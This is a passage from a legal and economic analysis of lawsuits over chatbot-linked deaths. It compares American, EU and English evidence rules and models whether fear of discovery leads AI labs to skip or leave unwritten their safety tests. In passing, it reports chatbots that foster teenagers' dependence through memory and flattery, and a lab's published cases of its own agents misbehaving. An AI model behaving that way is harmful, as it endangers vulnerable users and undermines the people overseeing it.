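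A single family might struggle to pay $80,000 on top of the main expert's fee, and even if it wins, it usually can't recover the full cost of its experts. The 33 coordinated plaintiffs in San Francisco could split the same bill, at about $2,400 each. They would still need separate experts on each person's history, because testing the chatbot can't identify the other pressures in that person's life.

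### What judges and jurors understand

The rules on expert evidence assume that judges can recognise a bad method, but research gives some reason to doubt this. Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges across the United States about the *Daubert* questions. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof), and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

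Those figures may exaggerate the problem, because explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than applying it with help from two sets of lawyers. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested something closer to a judge's actual work by giving 144 Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study that an expert wanted to use as evidence. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence.

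Jurors did slightly better in a similar experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009). In it, 248 people eligible for jury service read a summary of a trial in which an expert described his own study. Participants rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when a second factor could explain the result or when the person running the study knew which result to expect.

An expert testing a chatbot can easily change the system prompt and the model version together, and then nobody can tell which change reduced the harmful answers. If the psychologists grading the answers know which ones came from the supposedly safer version, they may grade those more leniently. Jurors probably won't notice either mistake unaided, so the other side's lawyer should be ready to point them out. To check the grading, it would help to have a second expert regrade the answers without knowing which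 version produced them.

Jurors can still learn a good deal from a full explanation. Hans and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the Jury Box*, showed a videotaped mock trial about mitochondrial DNA to 480 people from a Delaware jury pool. The jurors understood the evidence moderately well, though they got some definitions and inferences wrong, and those with more education in mathematics and science understood it better. The trial was much shorter than a real one, and DNA matching is probably more familiar to jurors than a language model, so this result does not guarantee that jurors would follow testimony about activations.

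The way an expert presents a number can matter as much as the listener's training. In an experiment with 127 German law students and 27 legal professionals, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) described DNA evidence either in probabilities or in counts of people. About 1% of the students and 13% of the professionals correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA when given probabilities, compared with 44% and 68% when given counts.

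An expert explaining a lab's violence detector should therefore not just say that it has "a false-positive rate of 0.1%", which jurors may take to mean a 99.9% chance that a flagged user is dangerous. Counts of correct and false alarms would be clearer. More than half of the German students still got the answer wrong with the counts, so the expert should also state the conclusion, for example that fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is planning violence.

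## How do European rules on evidence differ?

Most courts in continental Europe have no broad discovery. Each side files the documents that support its own case, and a judge may order a party to produce a particular document if the other side can identify it. Lawyers can't question the opponent's employees under oath before trial. A family suing an AI lab in Germany could therefore lose without learning that the lab had tested its chatbot on suicidal users.

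The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, changes this for people injured by defective products. It requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable without proof of fault, and an injured person can ask the court for the manufacturer's evidence.

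The directive covers products that companies first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which gives no such right to evidence, so the new directive would not help the family of someone who died in 2025 after using GPT-4o. An old chatbot can count as a new product if an update substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets another test, the update must increase or change the danger and alter the product in a way its maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. A lab that switches its chatbot to a new model in 2027 may argue that it had always planned the switch, so the chatbot does not count as a new product.

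### Who can claim, and for what harm?

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain the reasons for its rules. According to these recitals, software is a product even if people use it over the internet, and AI systems are software. OpenAI's defence in the United States that ChatGPT is a service would probably fail under the directive.

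Only human beings can claim for their own injuries, although heirs and insurers can take over a claim. National law decides whether relatives can claim for their own suffering. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A breach of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough.

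Chatbot cases face a more serious obstacle, because the recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product. Wagner (2026), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, advised the German parliament that a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice therefore falls outside product liability, even if it injures someone. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, relied on the EU Court of Justice's 2021 *Krone* decision, which concerned an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

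Wagner's argument is stronger for a chatbot that gives one wrong dose than for one that encourages a teenager's dependence over several months, because in the second case the family is complaining about how the software behaves. The recitals also state that the maker of a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Families would be wise to base their claims on features such as memory and flattery, not on a false statement. If the Court of Justice accepts Wagner's view in full, they will lose both the claim and the directive's right to evidence.

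### Articles 9 and 10

Article 9 applies once a lawsuit has begun. A claimant who presents "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim" can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can make a similar request, so a lab might ask for the contents of a dead user's phone.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the recitals warn against "non-specific searches". The judge must consider trade secrets and other people's interests, and can limit who reads a document or attends a hearing.

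The judge may also require the company to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. The company may then have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has. For example, a lab might have to turn scattered test scores into one dated table, but it would not have to run new tests. In an American court, Rule 34 would not require the lab to create that table.

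Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if any of the following is true:

- The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include a record-keeping duty under the EU AI Act.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or foreseeable use.

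If the claimant establishes a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that one caused the other.

A separate presumption covers technically complex cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if they would be excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure and the claimant shows they are likely. The recitals give AI as an example and state that the claimant need not explain how the system works.

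This matters because many European courts normally require a high degree of probability. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot's defect contributed to a death. An American plaintiff would win on that point, but a German one would ordinarily lose. With the presumption, 60% would probably be enough for the German plaintiff too, although the lab can rebut this presumption and all the others.

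### One request in two systems

Suppose a 17-year-old in Munich dies in 2027 after months of conversations with a chatbot that went on sale that January. Her parents have transcripts of the conversations and want the lab's red-team results on self-harm. The table compares their position with that of a family in an American federal court.

| | American federal court | German court applying the directive |
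|---|---|---|
| First step | Survive a motion to dismiss, then send the lab a request | Sue, present evidence that makes the claim plausible, then ask the judge to order disclosure |
| Likely scope | Reports and transcripts for this version and similar ones, messages about the results, depositions of testers | Reports on self-harm for the version she used, perhaps with transcripts; no depositions |
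| Who makes the material intelligible | The family's own expert | The lab, if the judge orders it, and often an expert whom the judge appoints |
| Cost of refusing | Legal costs at first, then penalties as severe as losing the case by default | The judge presumes a defect unless the lab proves otherwise; national law may add penalties |

The parents can probably show that their claim is plausible using only the conversations. People shot by a stranger who used a chatbot would find this harder. The Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe may be worse for them in Europe than in America, because in America they need only allege facts at this stage.

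The scope of disclosure is narrower partly because the European claim does not depend on fault. An email proving that managers knew of the danger is central to an American claim for punitive damages, which European courts rarely award, but it may be irrelevant to whether the chatbot was defective.

That changes if the lab argues that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Its red-team results then become plainly relevant, since a test that found the fault would disprove the defence. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm also warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so the parents might obtain comments from the lab's lawyers that an American family could not.

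An order requiring the lab to explain the results saves the parents money but lets the lab decide how to present the results. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that withheld examples can change an expert's view of a summary. The parents should therefore also ask for a sample of transcripts.

Presuming a defect is a weak penalty for a lab with very bad results, because those results would probably have proved the defect anyway. The lab loses little by refusing to disclose them, and it keeps the transcripts out of court. The parents would still have to link the defect to the death. They could argue that suicide is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes, but under the recitals judges should rely mainly on similar cases, and there are few so far. If a lab keeps defying the court, an American judge can treat disputed facts as proved. European judges will need similar powers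 under national law, because member states set any other penalties under the directive.

The parents may also be able to get evidence through an American court. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a federal judge order a person or company in the judge's district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. This could be especially useful for getting evidence from an outside evaluator in California, since Article 9 covers only the parties. The judge can refuse, and is more likely to if the German court could order the same disclosure itself.

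### Which countries have adopted the directive?

In August 2026, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had prepared drafts, and seven had taken earlier steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament scheduled a vote on its new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

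If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, its injured residents are at a disadvantage, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to create a right to evidence that national law lacks. The injured person might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

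### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have added rights to evidence and presumptions about causation to national fault-based liability laws. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

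Without that law, someone who sues over a privacy violation or discrimination by an AI system must rely on national rules of evidence. The same would apply to wrong medical advice if Wagner is right about information. Wagner supported the law's withdrawal but objects to the patchwork of rules that remains in Germany, where patent owners and victims of price-fixing have a right to evidence but people badly hurt in road accidents do not. He calls this absurd and wants one right to evidence for all civil cases.

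The European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026, and Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Jahangir (2026) interviewed another supporter, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But public authorities enforce most of the act, and it gives an injured person no general right to a lab's evidence in a lawsuit.

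### Industry's objections and consumer groups' demands

Germany's chambers of commerce argued against the new disclosure rules in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), saying that a procedure resembling American discovery contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure. They also feared that competitors would use injured people's lawsuits to obtain trade secrets, and that courts would hold failed tests against a company unless it had recorded what it improved afterwards. The industry federation BDI wants judges to interpret the rules narrowly, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestages (2026).

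Some of this is exaggerated. If a company fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes only that the product is defective, and the company can rebut that presumption. DIHK was wrong to write that the company loses the case. The German government also estimated in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that court-ordered disclosure would cost all companies together only about €26,000 a year. That figure probably assumes very few requests, and one dispute over a lab's transcripts could easily cost more.

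DIHK has a better argument about secrecy. German judges can fine someone up to €100,000 for misusing confidential evidence, but a trade secret may be worth far more. At least one person from each side must also be allowed to see the evidence. DIHK prefers Austria's approach, in which the judge can have the secret disclosed only to a court-appointed expert, and wants that expert to give the court a summary that leaves the secret out. Wagner also supports this kind of closed procedure, though he concedes that it limits the claimant's right to be heard. The parents in Munich would have to accept an expert's conclusions about test results that they, and perhaps their lawyer, could not read. An American "attorneys' eyes only" label would at least let their lawyer and their own expert check the results.

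The consumer federation vzbv, in comments published by the Bundestag, welcomed the government's decision not to set a rigid threshold for plausibility, because some consumers know much more than others about what happened to them. It also asked for three additions:

- People should be able to demand evidence before they sue. Wagner sees little need for this, because a company that expects a court order has a reason to disclose early and discourage a hopeless claim.
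- They should have access to the files of product safety authorities. Wagner doubts that the directive lets a member state grant this, but the recitals list evidence from third parties among the matters it does not regulate.
- They should be free to pass confidential evidence of wrongdoing to recognised consumer organisations.

### Disclosure in England

English courts require broad disclosure of documents but ordinarily don't allow American-style depositions. In a typical injury claim, a lab must make a reasonable search for documents that damage its own case or support the family's. Unlike an American lab, it must disclose them without waiting for a request. A judge can also order disclosure before the lawsuit starts, or from an outsider such as an independent evaluator, if the family meets stricter conditions.

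England is also fairly strict about claims of privilege over safety reports. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow wanted the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had written it both to prevent future accidents and to prepare for her claim. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. A lab that tested its chatbot after a death, partly to fix the chatbot, would have the same difficulty claiming privilege over the results.

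Each side usually hires its own expert, but the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. A judge decides the case without a jury. The family can use the lab's documents only for that lawsuit, unless the judge or the lab permits another use or someone reads or refers to the documents at a public hearing.

The new directive does not apply in England, but Northern Ireland has to adopt it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. An English family would rely on negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is unclear whether that act treats software on its own as a product. If the lab refused to disclose its red-team results, the judge could assume they were unfavourable or, in a serious case, strike out the lab's defence.

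## Does the risk of disclosure change what labs test and write down?

A lab that expects a jury to read its red-team report has a reason to ask the testers for their findings by phone instead, or not to commission the testing at all. Evidence from other industries suggests that fear of lawsuits strongly affects what companies write down but has less effect on whether they test. There is very little direct evidence about AI labs.

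### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to test a chatbot that is already on the market for a particular hazard. The test costs c and finds the hazard with probability p. Fixing the hazard costs F and saves the lab B in liability for future injuries. But the test report also adds R to what the lab must pay people the chatbot has already hurt, because it helps them prove their cases. A lab that cares only about money will run the test if

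p(B − F − R) > c.

Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a problem. Fixing the problem would cost the lab $10 million and save it $50 million. If the finding adds nothing to the lab's liability, the test is worth 0.2 × (50 − 10) − 1, or $7 million, to the lab. If the finding adds more than $35 million, the test is no longer worth running. A lab that won't fix what it finds gains nothing from the test, however little liability the finding adds. It pays for the test and raises its expected liability by 20% of the amount a finding would add.

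R comes from injuries that happened before the test. There are none before release, so a lab willing to fix problems has little to fear from testing then. The threat of disclosure should mainly discourage tests of products already in use, and investigations after somebody has died.

Language models are also hard to fix completely. If the fix prevents only 60% of the later liability, it saves the lab 30 instead of 50, and testing no longer saves it money overall once R exceeds 15.

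The lab could also run the test without writing down the result. Suppose R is 30 with a written report and 10 without one, but engineers working from memory prevent only 80% of the injuries they would prevent with a report. The written test is worth 0.2 × (50 − 10 − 30) − 1, or $1 million, to the lab. The unwritten test is worth 0.2 × (40 − 10 − 10) − 1, or $3 million. The lab would choose the unwritten test, even though it would prevent fewer injuries.

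### How the liability rule changes the incentive

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) compares how strict liability and negligence affect a company's incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014). Strict liability gives a company the right incentive to investigate, because it pays for injuries whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, whether the incentive is right depends on the details of the rule, including whether a court can blame the company for failing to investigate.

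If strict liability worked perfectly, R would be zero, since the lab would owe earlier victims the same amount with or without the report. In practice, some victims cannot prove a defect without the lab's records, and punitive damages depend on what its managers knew. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could therefore discourage testing. If it removed strict liability, the lab's knowledge would matter more in every case, and the lab would risk more liability by learning of a danger. By contrast, California's rule on failure to warn encourages testing, because a developer can be liable for a risk that it could have discovered.

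In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied the related question of whether companies should have to tell consumers what they learn. In their model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If it must publish the answer, the information is worth less to it because bad news reduces sales, so fewer companies investigate. If companies may keep quiet, more of them investigate and the public hears good news more often, but never hears bad news. Buyers are suspicious of a silent company, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never investigated.

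Either rule can be better for society when companies face no liability or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because buyers know they will be compensated. That result applies poorly to the chatbot deaths, since no payment compensates the person who died. Discovery also differs from the disclosure Polinsky and Shavell considered, because it comes after the harm and usually reaches only the people who sue.

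Insurance can further weaken a lab's incentive to investigate. A lab that does not know how dangerous its chatbot is can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its chatbot is more dangerous than average and that its insurance will cost more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company might therefore refuse information about its own risks even if the information were free.

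### Do jurors punish companies for studying a danger?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the risk of such fires and the cost of design changes. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* discusses this case and a $250 million award against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy. Chrysler had calculated that a stronger door latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. A judge later cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the Chrysler award.

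Viscusi, an economist, tested whether a company's cost-benefit analysis itself provoked jurors by giving almost 500 people eligible for jury service different descriptions of a car accident. In some, the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits and decided not to make it. In others, it had done no analysis. Participants awarded more in punitive damages when the company had done an analysis, even a sound one. Awards rose further when the company used the higher value for a human life that government agencies use, apparently because the larger number gave jurors a higher starting point.

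In two more experiments, reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis. Jury instructions written to correct the problem did not help. Judges may do better, since a sample of state judges in Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* made fewer errors about risk and damages than mock jurors did.

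In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts the original result for the sake of argument but questions the explanation. He suggests that participants may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money, which is a disagreement about values rather than a mistake. He also points out that such experiments can show that an effect exists but cannot measure its size in real trials.

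Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, is harsher about the wider programme of mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed. Exxon had paid for much of that research while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In one experiment by Viscusi's colleagues, the case summary was 13 sentences long, and only two gave the defendant's side. Vidmar also cites data from Florida's state courts, where juries made about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. About 7% of them, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

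The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that a cost-benefit memo can anger jurors, but weak evidence that a safety test would. Viscusi's participants read about a company that had put a price on a safety improvement and rejected it. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be a launch memo recording that the lab rejected a self-harm filter because it would shorten conversations.

Companies may respond to such verdicts by restricting the words their employees use. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, quotes a confidential GM memo that told staff to avoid "judgment words", including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "Corvair-like" and "you're toast". GM officials classified a faulty ignition switch, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags, as a matter of "convenience".

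GM estimated in 2007 that recalling the cars would cost $100 million, and did not begin a recall until 2014. By then it attributed 13 deaths to the switch. At the government's figure of $9.1 million per life, preventing them would have been worth $118 million. The administrator of GM's settlements had accepted 50 death claims by January 2015, which raises the total to $455 million. Viscusi thinks fear of litigation probably helped to create this culture, but he concedes nobody has established the link.

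### Lawyers who prefer no written report

The best evidence on written records comes from investigations of data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the 23 lawyers who worked on breaches always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

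When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. One gave investigators the guideline "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several did not want recommendations in writing, because a client who followed only three of nine recommendations could look negligent after the next attack.

Investigators thought that giving advice orally instead of in a written report made companies less safe. Nobody can usefully read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and the employee who hears the advice may leave before anyone acts on it. Technical staff also lose a document they could use to ask for a bigger budget. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report if the company had behaved well, so a company's archive may therefore leave out the failures from which it could learn most.

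Several lawyers blamed the shift away from written reports on the 2020 ruling that Capital One had to produce its breach report. One said that about 75% of cases had ended with a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now ended without one. But lawyers often preferred not to have a final report even before the ruling, according to *Investigative Realities* (2017), the law firm Covington's guide to working with forensic investigators.

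Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They did not record the conversations, because early participants were uncomfortable being recorded, and they did not interview companies' own general counsel. They sent a summary of the findings to everyone they had interviewed and made only minor changes as a result. A companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), *Lessons Lost*, adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the results, but it also relies on 69 interviews by the same team, so it is not independent confirmation.

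Interviewees described a different pattern for security tests that companies run before any breach. Lawyers said they toned down alarming language in these assessments, and one had asked for a bad report to remain a draft. Although courts rarely protect such tests from discovery, most people who discussed whether companies would stop testing thought the danger was "more theoretical rather than real", because preventing an attack was worth far more than avoiding a damaging document. Some lawyers disagreed, but the majority view is roughly what the formula predicts, since R is small before anyone has been hurt.

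### Google's deleted chats

Google is a clearer case of a company reducing its written record because of litigation. In a September 2008 memo, its senior lawyer and an engineering executive reminded employees that the company faced several legal and regulatory matters, and asked them to think before they wrote. Google also set its internal chat system not to save conversations by default. One-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on.

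Google kept this default after Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued it over its app store in 2020. It let about 380 employees who were required to preserve evidence decide for themselves which chats to save. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process". He later told the jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic that December.

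In the government's case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta described a training course called "Communicate with Care". Google had taught employees to add a lawyer to some sensitive messages and label them privileged. In an earlier presentation, Google told its search team to avoid terms such as "market share" and "network effects". Google's lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents that turned out not to be privileged.

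Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. But he imposed no sanctions, because he had already found against Google on the main question and the missing chats would not have changed that. Judge Leonie Brinkema did the same in April 2025 in a case over Google's advertising business. A company could reasonably conclude from these decisions that deleting chats is risky but often goes unpunished.

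All three cases show that Google, a large AI developer, had taught its employees to write with future lawsuits in mind. But the cases concerned competition, and none of the judges found that Google had avoided a safety test.

### Evidence from AI labs

No public document or testimony appears to show an AI lab cancelling a test of its chatbot because it feared a lawsuit. In the nearest example, the D.C. Superior Court found probable cause to believe that Meta had used legal advice to "block" and "limit" research, though that research was about teenagers on social media.

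This lack of evidence means little, because privilege would usually protect a lawyer's advice against running a test from disclosure. If labs respond to lawsuits, the effect should be strongest at OpenAI after August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Lawyers for the families could look for it by counting OpenAI's written reports on self-harm in each quarter before and after that date. They could also request any guidance to staff on wording. A fall in the number of reports would suggest an effect but not prove it, because OpenAI might have replaced reports with an automated dashboard.

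Labs also have good reasons to keep records. If a plaintiff alleges that a lab rushed its testing, the lab's best answer is a dated test plan with the results attached. The lab's expert needs records to rely on, and its corporate representative needs them to prepare. Publishing a risk can also help a lab answer a claim that it failed to warn of that risk. Rule 407 reduces the legal risk of acting on a bad result, since plaintiffs cannot use the repair to prove fault.

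Labs publish some findings that make them look bad. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR unpublished examples for its critical review. These examples are evidence that labs don't hide everything a plaintiff might use. They are weaker evidence about the records that matter in a death case, because a lab takes a smaller legal risk when it describes an incident with no injured person ready to sue. A list of published cases also doesn't show how many a lab left out.

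On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, but reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

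Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break an information policy while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Judging between them would require knowing what the policy said, what the researchers sent and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages before, and none of that is public. The dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders, whatever the company intended, but they do not show that OpenAI cancelled a test, destroyed a record or acted because of a lawsuit.

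California's new protection for AI whistleblowers would probably not have settled the matter. It covers certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company, but not those who report it only to a private evaluator such as METR.

### Laws that require records

Some laws now limit a lab's freedom to leave things unwritten.

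| Law | When it applies | What the lab must record or report | How long it must keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Five years for material it redacts from a published document |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From 1 January 2027 | Similar documents, and serious incidents within 72 hours | Probably similar to California |
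| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, including how the lab tested the model; for the most capable models, adversarial tests and serious incidents | Ten years, for the EU representative of a foreign lab |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Ten years for documentation, at least six months for logs |

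SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One teenager's suicide and tests of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager are mostly outside this definition. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

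Another California law, SB 243, is closer to the subject of the death suits because it requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number would be useful to a plaintiff, though it does not show how often the chatbot should have made a referral and did not.

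New York's law was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have required labs to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as they offered the model plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and appear to have dropped that requirement.

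The European definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. It includes an AI malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to one person's death, so a suicide after conversations with a chatbot might qualify. Models on sale before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

Labs write these documents for regulators, but a plaintiff can request the lab's own copies in discovery. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests to the state. That exemption does not appear to stop a plaintiff from requesting the same report from the lab.

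### Possible remedies

A privilege for AI safety testing could be modelled on the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot order anyone to produce that analysis. They can still order production of the patient's medical records and other original documents. In an AI version, a bereaved family could obtain the transcripts and scores but not the lab's discussion of what went wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar rule for data breaches, under which confidentiality would not depend on hiring a lawyer and would come with a duty to disclose specific forensic evidence.

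If this reduced R from 40 to 10 in the earlier example, the lab would gain $5 million from the test instead of losing $1 million. The main objection is that companies would stretch the privilege to cover ordinary records. A Florida hospital tried to use the 2005 act to withhold incident reports that state law required, and the state's supreme court rejected the claim in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). A privilege would also protect a lab that found a danger and ignored it, conduct that punitive damages are meant to punish. A legislature could reduce this problem by ending the privilege if the lab left a known hazard unfixed for, say, 90 days.

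The breach interviews suggest that any privilege should cover only analysis done after an incident. Companies mostly seem to test before incidents even without a privilege, so protecting pre-release results would deny plaintiffs a lot of evidence and probably lead to few extra tests.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence to certain claims over a data breach if its security programme meets a recognised standard. A similar safe harbour could protect labs that test their models to an agreed standard, but a lab might then test and do nothing about the results. In the example, a lab that earned full protection by testing would spend $1 million to avoid an expected $10 million in liability, and would have no financial reason to spend another $10 million on the fix. The protection would have to depend on the fix as well, and a court would need to see the test results to judge the fix. A safe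 harbour that blocked only punitive damages would leave the lab with a stronger reason to fix the hazard than full protection would.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their products in good faith. Their tests would produce evidence even if a lab preferred not to look for it, but the lab would have to distinguish these researchers from people who claim to be researchers only after they are caught misusing the product.

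A duty to write down every test result would prevent labs from running unwritten tests, but it could also lead them to skip tests that remained voluntary. Suppose a written report would add 40 to a lab's liability for earlier injuries, while an unwritten finding would add only 10. The lab would gain $3 million from running the test unwritten but lose $1 million if it had to write a report, so a duty to write one would lead it not to run the test. This could happen under SB 53 because it lets each developer design much of its own testing.

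Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. Their examples show that real rules give governments much less control. American regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An AI regulator would have a harder task because it would have to choose which of millions of possible conversations to test, and a lab could pass the required tests without looking any further.

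The fine doesn't have to be large if the regulator reliably detects missing tests. With R at 45, the lab loses a net $2 million by testing, so a fine of just over $2 million would be enough to make it test if the regulator caught every lab that skipped testing. If the regulator caught only one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $20 million.

Courts can already hold a company liable for failing to learn about its product's dangers, without waiting for a regulator to act. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific knowledge and test its products. A jury could likewise find a lab negligent for failing to run an obvious test for suicide risk. The drawback is that almost any missing test looks obvious after a death. The lab's best protection would be a test plan, written before the release, explaining which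 risks the lab chose to examine and why.
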